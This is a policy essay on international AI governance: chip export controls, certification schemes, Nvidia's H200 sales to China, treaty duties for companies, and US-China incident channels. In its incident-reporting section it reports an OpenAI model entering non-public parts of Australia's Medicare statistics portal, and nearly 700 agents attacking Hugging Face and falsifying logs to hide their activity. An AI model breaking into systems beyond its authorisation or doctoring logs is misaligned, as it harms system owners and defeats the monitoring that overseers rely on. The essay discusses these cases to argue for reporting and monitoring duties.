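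The three commitments support one another. Countries give something up when they regulate, and the shared benefits compensate them. Chip controls stop outsiders from ignoring the rules and overtaking the members. The allied countries in O'Keefe's proposal were well placed to impose such controls in 2024, since they accounted for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to print them.

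Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. He proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries with internationally certified regulation could import the best chips. A registry would give each chip an identity so that auditors could check where it had gone.

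The benefits are harder to design. A country that received chips or model parameters could leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe therefore wants generous benefits that a departing member could not use against the others. Paid access suits this purpose well because the company can cut a customer off. But the American government, which owned the reactor fuel it offered in the 1950s, does not own the models. It would have to buy access for its partners or persuade the companies to provide it.

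O'Keefe still thinks the plan works best if private companies do most frontier development, because governments find it easier to regulate a company than to restrict their own military projects. This is an advantage of commercial AI, though governments may also regulate a company leniently if they regard it as a national champion.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) discuss trade in more detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify a country's regulation of civilian AI and leave national regulators to deal with the companies. This would give foreign inspectors less chance to learn a developer's secrets.

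Suppose Country A has a large market and makes advanced chips, while Country B has a smaller AI industry that sells mostly to A. The scheme would work as follows:

1. The organisation agrees minimum safety standards with national regulators. Each country has to license its largest training runs, the companies that carry them out and its big data centres.
2. The organisation examines each country's laws and whether its regulator enforces them. A passes. B fails because its regulator has never refused a licence.
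3. A bans imports of B's AI products, and of other goods whose makers relied on them.
4. A also stops selling advanced chips to B.
5. B reforms its regulator, passes a second examination and returns to A's market.

B's decision at the last step depends on what it can earn. In this invented example, its AI companies make $6 billion a year from sales in A and $2 billion elsewhere, and the safety rules cost them $1 billion.

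| | Profit from A | Profit elsewhere | Cost of the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B stays out | 0 | $2 billion | 0 | $2 billion |
| B qualifies | $6 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |

B gains $5 billion by qualifying, and it would also avoid losing A's chips. But if it earned only $500 million from A and $7.5 billion elsewhere, it would do better to stay out unless it badly needed the chips.

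A might also weaken or abandon its ban, because its own businesses may like B's cheap products and lobby for an exception. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that A would lose its own certificate if it let B's products in. The other members would then have to cut off A. This requires more than two members, and it could fail badly if a big market left, because the remaining members might then decide that enforcing the bans was no longer worthwhile.

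The United States can already bar a country's airlines if its government does not meet international safety standards, and ports can detain ships from countries that break maritime rules. The chemical weapons treaty and the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions were more likely to achieve their aims, though governments may put such provisions mainly into treaties they already care about.

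Stopping an aircraft is much easier than stopping software. Customs officers can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with a certified model, and a model that anyone can download may never pass through customs. The example also depends on B being small. If B had a market as large as A's and made its own chips, the ban would hurt both countries, and A might hesitate to impose it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers agree less about AI than they did about nuclear technology, where they all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

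### American chip rules for other countries

The United States has already tried to make access to chips depend on where the buyer is, though without an international standard. Its January 2025 export rule divided the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could buy nothing, and the large group in between, which included NATO members such as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, faced limits. Critics, including the American chip industry's trade association, called the system unrealistic and unenforceable, according to Turkel in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

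On 16 November 2026 it released a narrower replacement, which was due to take effect three days later. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, so the new rule covers remote use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. On the assumptions used earlier, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule affects many customers with far less computing power than frontier developers.

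It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. The Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, much as Country A does in the example. Unlike in the example, however, a country cannot earn access by regulating AI well. The rule concerns who gets the chips, and Washington alone decides whether a country has done enough. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that officials will consider applications case by case, which leaves room for companies to lobby over each one.

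### Nvidia and the H200

Nvidia designs the chips that most frontier developers use, and it has consistently wanted to sell them to China. China once provided 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of one of these, the H20, in April 2025 but allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025).

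In December 2025 President Trump announced that he had agreed with President Xi to allow sales of the much stronger H200, with the American government taking 25 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products. The following month, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications and began to consider each on its merits. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

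- sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers for use at home
- sales could not reduce the supply available to American buyers
- buyers had to follow procedures for screening customers
- an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips
- the chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff

None of these conditions required a Chinese developer to test its models, report a training run or admit inspectors. Eisenhower's successors supplied reactors in exchange for safeguards, but Trump gave up one of the best inducements the United States had, mostly for money.

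Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had lobbied for months against a ban on chip sales to China, arguing that it would help Chinese chipmakers. Officials also claimed that sales would strengthen American technology. If Chinese developers kept relying on Nvidia, Washington could threaten to cut them off later. But chips already delivered would still help China catch up, and the threat would work only if Beijing let its companies become dependent.

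In January Beijing told some companies to buy Nvidia's H200 only in special circumstances. It worried that chips passing through the United States might contain hidden weaknesses (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, 2026), and it wanted demand for Chinese chips. By 11 May the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the sellers had requested (Huamani and Rugaber, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Yet Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three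 unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s delivered under Chinese import licences in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers. About 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

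Nvidia then stopped the sales, although the government had not ordered it to. Huang had resigned in November over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). On 17 November, the day after the government issued its rule on remote access, acting chief executive Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia no longer shipped these chips to China. She did not say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions. The January policy was still in place, so Nvidia could resume sales to licensed buyers.

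Huang soon returned at Trump's urging, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*. Nvidia then announced that some foreign data centres would have to use software that reports the identity and location of their chips, and that its staff would check sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company also supported a law to strengthen the remote access rule. A seller that can track its products could be very useful to an international inspectorate. Canada had no comparable way to check on its reactor in India.

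But Nvidia adopted these measures under pressure from Congress, and its earlier assurances are a reason for caution. Huang had claimed for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China. The Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China.

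### What customers can demand

AI companies depend on foreign customers, so a middle power (a country with some influence but no frontier industry to match America's or China's) might be able to set conditions for entering its market. Europe's privacy law is an encouraging precedent, because large American technology companies changed their policies to comply and many other governments copied the law. The European Union can also fine AI developers that break its rules.

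In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a call for mandatory safety testing, common standards and a possible United Nations body to verify compliance. Signatories included middle powers such as Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but India, Japan, South Korea and Britain had not signed. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in The Tribune, argues that competition between the United States and China for markets gives countries such as India leverage over the rules. The call's proposals, as The Tribune lists them, do not include closing markets to developers that refuse to comply.

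A customer has less leverage when other buyers are waiting. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, but Kress said the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's total revenue (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Washington imposed licences on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia even though they were valuable customers. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, so in this case the supplier's government had more influence on the customer than the other way round.

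Model developers may be easier to influence than Nvidia. Anthropic needs sales to pay for its computing commitments, so losing the whole European market would hurt it, much more than losing a small country would. Middle powers that supply something essential are in an even stronger position. The Netherlands, for example, could disrupt chip production by withholding ASML's machines.

The two leading powers can also offer middle powers separate deals. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to use data centres, investment and AI applications to become countries' preferred partner. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Countries that bargain separately may get good terms without asking developers for any safety measures.

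China's free models limit the conditions Washington can attach to the use of American ones. Suppose access to American models is worth $10 billion a year to a country, and a downloadable Chinese model would provide $8 billion of that benefit. The country would accept conditions from Washington that cost it up to $2 billion a year. Without the Chinese model, it might accept conditions costing up to $10 billion. Brazil was in a similar position in 1975, when the West German offer made American conditions easier to refuse.

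A free alternative also helps the country bargain with an American company for a lower price or fewer restrictions. It helps a government that wants safer models much less. If that government bans an American model for failing a safety test, its citizens can download an untested Chinese one, whose developer may have no local sales for the government to threaten.

The Boston Global Forum's *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* claims that DeepSeek's open model makes its users dependent on Chinese infrastructure, and says the United States should support an open model of its own. The claim is doubtful for users who run the model on their own machines. These users still need chips, so an agreement among chip suppliers could keep some influence over large users even after the models are free. But China is trying to make its own chips, and O'Keefe admits that its succeeding would seriously weaken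 his plan unless China joined it.

The London group faced a similar problem and included the Soviet Union from the start. China's draft export rules of October 2026 might make an arrangement like this possible for AI. If China adopted the rules and used them to stop developers from publishing their strongest models, foreign buyers could no longer get the newest ones for free, and China would have something to offer in a suppliers' agreement.

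## How treaty duties reach private companies

If the United States and China agreed to withhold their strongest models, the agreement would bind the two governments but not companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, because international law places few duties directly on companies. Each government would have to pass a domestic law that turns its promise into duties for companies, and a national authority would have to check that the companies comply. An international body would then check the governments. If any of these steps is missing, a government may break its promise without meaning to, or without anyone else finding out.

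### Private satellites and chemical plants

Governments faced this problem in space when private spaceflight barely existed. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate there. The United States was setting up a private company, Comsat, to run communications satellites, and refused. The compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Companies' activities there require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

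A government can't excuse a treaty violation by blaming a company. Its duty to supervise the company also continues after it has issued a licence. This would matter for AI because a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or offer it to new customers long after a regulator has approved it.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty leaves each state to decide how to supervise its private companies, and no international inspectorate checks whether it does. In the United States, one agency licenses launches and another licenses the radio frequencies that satellites use. For years no agency had a clear mandate to supervise newer activities such as asteroid mining.

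A company may get around even a regulator with a clear mandate by going abroad. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused to authorise four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because other operators might have trouble tracking them. Swarm launched them anyway the next month, on an Indian rocket. The company later paid $900,000 to settle the case, but nobody could bring the satellites back. A regulator that fined a developer for publishing a model's weights would have much the same problem, because it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

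The Chemical Weapons Convention is more specific about what governments must do at home. Article VII requires each member to:

- ban everyone on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, with criminal penalties
- apply those penalties to its own citizens abroad
- name a national authority to deal with the inspectorate and with other members
- tell the inspectorate which laws it has passed

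The inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, can then compare a government's declarations with what its inspectors find in the plants.

The United States was slow to carry out its part. It joined the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to companies until October 1998. The Commerce Department issued the detailed rules at the end of 1999, and inspectors first visited American commercial plants in May 2000. For three years the government had promised inspections that its companies had no legal duty to accept, while inspectors were already visiting European and Japanese plants. The law also let the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the treaty does not contain.

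Courts can read a domestic law more narrowly than prosecutors do. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the door handle, car and letterbox of her husband's lover. Prosecutors charged her under the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local crime of this kind. The ruling seems sensible for Bond, but an AI company facing a vaguely worded duty could similarly argue that the law does not clearly cover its conduct.

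Many other governments have also been slow to legislate. More than twenty years after the treaty took effect, over a third of its members still lacked legislation covering all its basic measures.

### What the law already requires of AI developers

A treaty on frontier AI would need domestic laws that require developers to report large training runs and serious incidents and to undergo independent audits, and that allow authorities to order them to stop work that breaks the rules.

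European Union law comes closest. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold of 10²⁵ operations or it becomes clear that it will. The developer must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

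The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and it mostly does not cover research and development done before a model goes on the market. Although the European Commission could keep a dangerous model out of Europe, it could not stop OpenAI from training it in Texas.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an independent audit or allow officials to halt a training run. Other California laws that took effect in 2026 cover matters such as summaries of training data and labels for AI-generated images, and would be of little use to a treaty partner.

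New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version they later agreed on with the governor dropped the ban.

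Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, so a foreign government would have to follow several state laws to learn what duties American developers have to the public. Under a treaty, the federal government would have to give its treaty partner the reports, but developers would file them with the state governments of California or New York. The Supreme Court has ruled that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, so the federal government would need either the states' cooperation or its own law to obtain the reports.

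No general federal law requires frontier developers to report training runs, admit auditors or stop training. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the department won those cases before Congress passed a replacement, the United States would have even less information to report under a treaty. The White House Accord provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. A president could try to impose these duties through emergency powers, which have the weaknesses already described.

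Chinese officials have strong powers over services offered to the public, including the power to suspend them. Since November 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report serious cyber incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. But the 2023 generative AI rules exempt developers that do not offer a service to the Chinese public, so the rules do not cover a model that a company is still training or uses only internally.

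| Law | Reports | Audits | Orders to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large models and serious incidents | The Commission can test models or appoint experts | Can remove a model from the European market |
| California's SB 53 | Critical incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical incidents | Not required | None |
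| China's rules on generative AI and cyber incidents | Serious cyber incidents | Security assessment before many public releases | Can suspend a public service |
| US federal law | No general duty | Voluntary | None written for frontier AI |

None of these laws clearly empowers an official to stop a large training run because of its size. A treaty that limited training would need new legislation in the United States, the European Union and probably China, while one that only required governments to warn one another about accidents could make more use of existing laws.

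### How Australia learned of a break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The company learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government in September.

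Nuclear law has a model for applying treaty duties to the activities of private companies. On 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Within months, governments agreed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires each member state to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may affect, including when the accident happens at a plant run by a private company under that state's jurisdiction.

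Suppose a similar AI treaty had been in force, with the United States and Australia as members. Suppose it gave companies 72 hours to report an incident to their own government, which then had another 24 hours to notify the affected country.

| Stage | What happened | What the duty would have required |
|---|---|---|
| June | The model enters the portal | OpenAI records what its agents do on outside systems and looks for break-ins |
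| August | OpenAI discovers the entry | OpenAI tells an American national authority within 72 hours |
| After the discovery | No treaty required the American government to act | The authority judges how serious the incident is and notifies Australia within 24 hours |
| September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | Australia, already informed, asks for the records it needs, and an international body checks whether Washington met its deadline |

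Australia would have heard within four days of OpenAI's discovery, but not before August, because neither deadline could start running until OpenAI knew what its model had done. A treaty would therefore have to require companies to monitor their agents as well as report what they find.

The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July shows the same weakness over a shorter period. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had those four days to guess who was behind the attack.

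A government also has to decide which incidents are worth reporting. Under California's law, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only when they do so in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The entry into the Medicare portal probably met neither test. An official in Washington who applied a similar standard could reasonably have decided not to tell Australia.

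Physical harm may be the wrong standard for deciding which AI incidents rival states must report. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who doubts that Washington or Beijing could assure the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. An agent that quietly enters a military supplier's network might alarm a government more than one that crashes a shopping website. A treaty could make any unauthorised entry into a government system reportable, whether or not it does damage.

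OpenAI was able to go directly to a friendly government, Australia's. A company whose agent had entered a Chinese government network might hesitate to do the same, because it would be disclosing a possible crime to a rival state and might reveal something about its models. A duty on governments would be most useful in that situation, because officials could decide what to share and speak for the country.

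### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed it for the first time as part of their trade negotiations. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the new talks. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

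*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House called the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, while Beijing said it would happen in November.

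The channel between the American and Chinese governments depends on domestic reporting rules that are missing. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Today, an American official might learn of an incident from a newspaper or from a company that reported it voluntarily.

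By 17 November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, had described a fuller agenda in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides would discuss which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what to do about a government that failed to report. If they agreed on that last point, the channel would begin to resemble a legal duty. The account also quoted Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, who thought his state could move ahead of Washington and build trust. California could offer a model for a reporting law, but the US Constitution bars it from making a treaty with China.

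In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their AI dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two weeks later, Gilad Abiri argued in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. China could apply a joint rule on this more easily because its developers already face security assessments. The American government would have to ask Congress for a law or rely on companies to comply voluntarily.

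According to the Taiwanese report, both governments had confirmed the next session for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by the end of the month, so it is unclear whether the session took place.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a person should always be involved in launching a major military operation. This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but neither requires new laws for companies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

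Neither Xi Jinping nor Donald Trump has promised binding rules for AI developers. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

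Other governments have asked for more than the US–China arrangement provides. In September, the leaders' "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" proposed safety tests and a United Nations body, which would fill two of the gaps in that arrangement. The call creates no legal duty, even for the countries that signed it. Their parliaments could make the tests compulsory for any model on sale in their own markets, as the European Union has partly done, but they would still have no authority over a model that a company in California or Hangzhou was training for its own use.

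### Licences or a ban

Two detailed proposals show how a treaty could reach companies more directly. Belfield would start with national regulation and then connect these systems to an international agency. A developer would have to notify its government before a frontier training run. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, which is the structured argument nuclear operators make to show that a plant is acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run, as they do rocket launches.

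Data centres would report how busy their chips were without revealing what they were computing. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not respond in time might be working on an undeclared run. Officials could halt such a run. They could also delay a model's release until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe.

Companies would have a reason to cooperate because only developers that accepted oversight could acquire enough chips for a frontier training run. Under Belfield's chip agreement, a whole country could also lose access to the best chips if one of its companies ignored its regulator, so the country's other companies would have a reason to complain.

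Belfield also considers moving the training of frontier AI models into a joint project of the United States, its allies and private companies. The partners could set the rules inside the project instead of policing several competing firms from outside.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping most frontier development instead of licensing it. They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and want to halt work towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to control it. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. Companies could keep running existing models. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover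 new models trained on that scale.

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Police and intelligence agencies in each country would find existing chips using compulsory reports, power records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. The chips would then go into monitored facilities. National laws would also ban some kinds of AI research, so the duties would fall on individual scientists as well as companies.

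Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. Belfield asks much less of companies, since a developer could keep building stronger models as long as it met the conditions. His plan is easier to start but leaves more room for error, because a regulator could misjudge a dangerous run and approve it. The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues does not depend on that judgement, though someone would still have to choose its threshold.

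### How many companies a regulator would watch

Both plans depend on governments being able to supervise the companies, which the AI industry's structure makes easier. Belfield thinks international governance could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, each doing only one or two frontier training runs a year, for a total of at most 20. A national authority could keep staff permanently at every company, which would have been impractical for the 2,000 or so American chemical sites that had to file reports. Suppliers are also easier to watch, since Belfield counted only one to three companies at many steps in the supply chain.

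These figures depend on where governments set the threshold. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer with 1,000 H100 chips could reach the draft ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A laboratory with 100 chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations in about three days. The draft agreement would therefore cover many start-ups and universities that Belfield's regulators could ignore.

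Belfield also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power. If progress came to depend on it less, more organisations would need supervision. A duty to report incidents already covers more organisations, because any business that runs an agent could let it get into somebody else's network.

AI developers might also move to countries with lower costs and lighter rules. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly for these reasons. Moving would be harder for an AI developer, which would need tens of thousands of chips, a large power supply, export licences and staff willing to follow. A treaty could also copy the chemical weapons rule on citizens abroad and keep a company subject to its home government's rules wherever it trained its models. A government might still weaken its rules if companies threatened to leave, even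 if none ever did.

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He wanted to keep investment and technology at home. If the government made this law, it would also make relocation harder, though American companies already have data centres in many countries.

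The small number of companies also creates a danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. If only a few firms understand frontier models, the authority has to hire from them, rely on their explanations and perhaps let them design its tests. Its staff may hope to return to the companies at a much higher salary.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, a government agency, was supposed to both promote and regulate the nuclear power industry, and critics thought it neglected safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

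An international check can limit the damage if other governments are able to act on their own judgement. The American aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the American regulator followed two days later. A foreign government could ban an American AI model from its market just as quickly, but a ban would not affect models that the company was still training or had never put on sale. For those, the government would need inspectors with a right to enter the company, or an American regulator it could trust.
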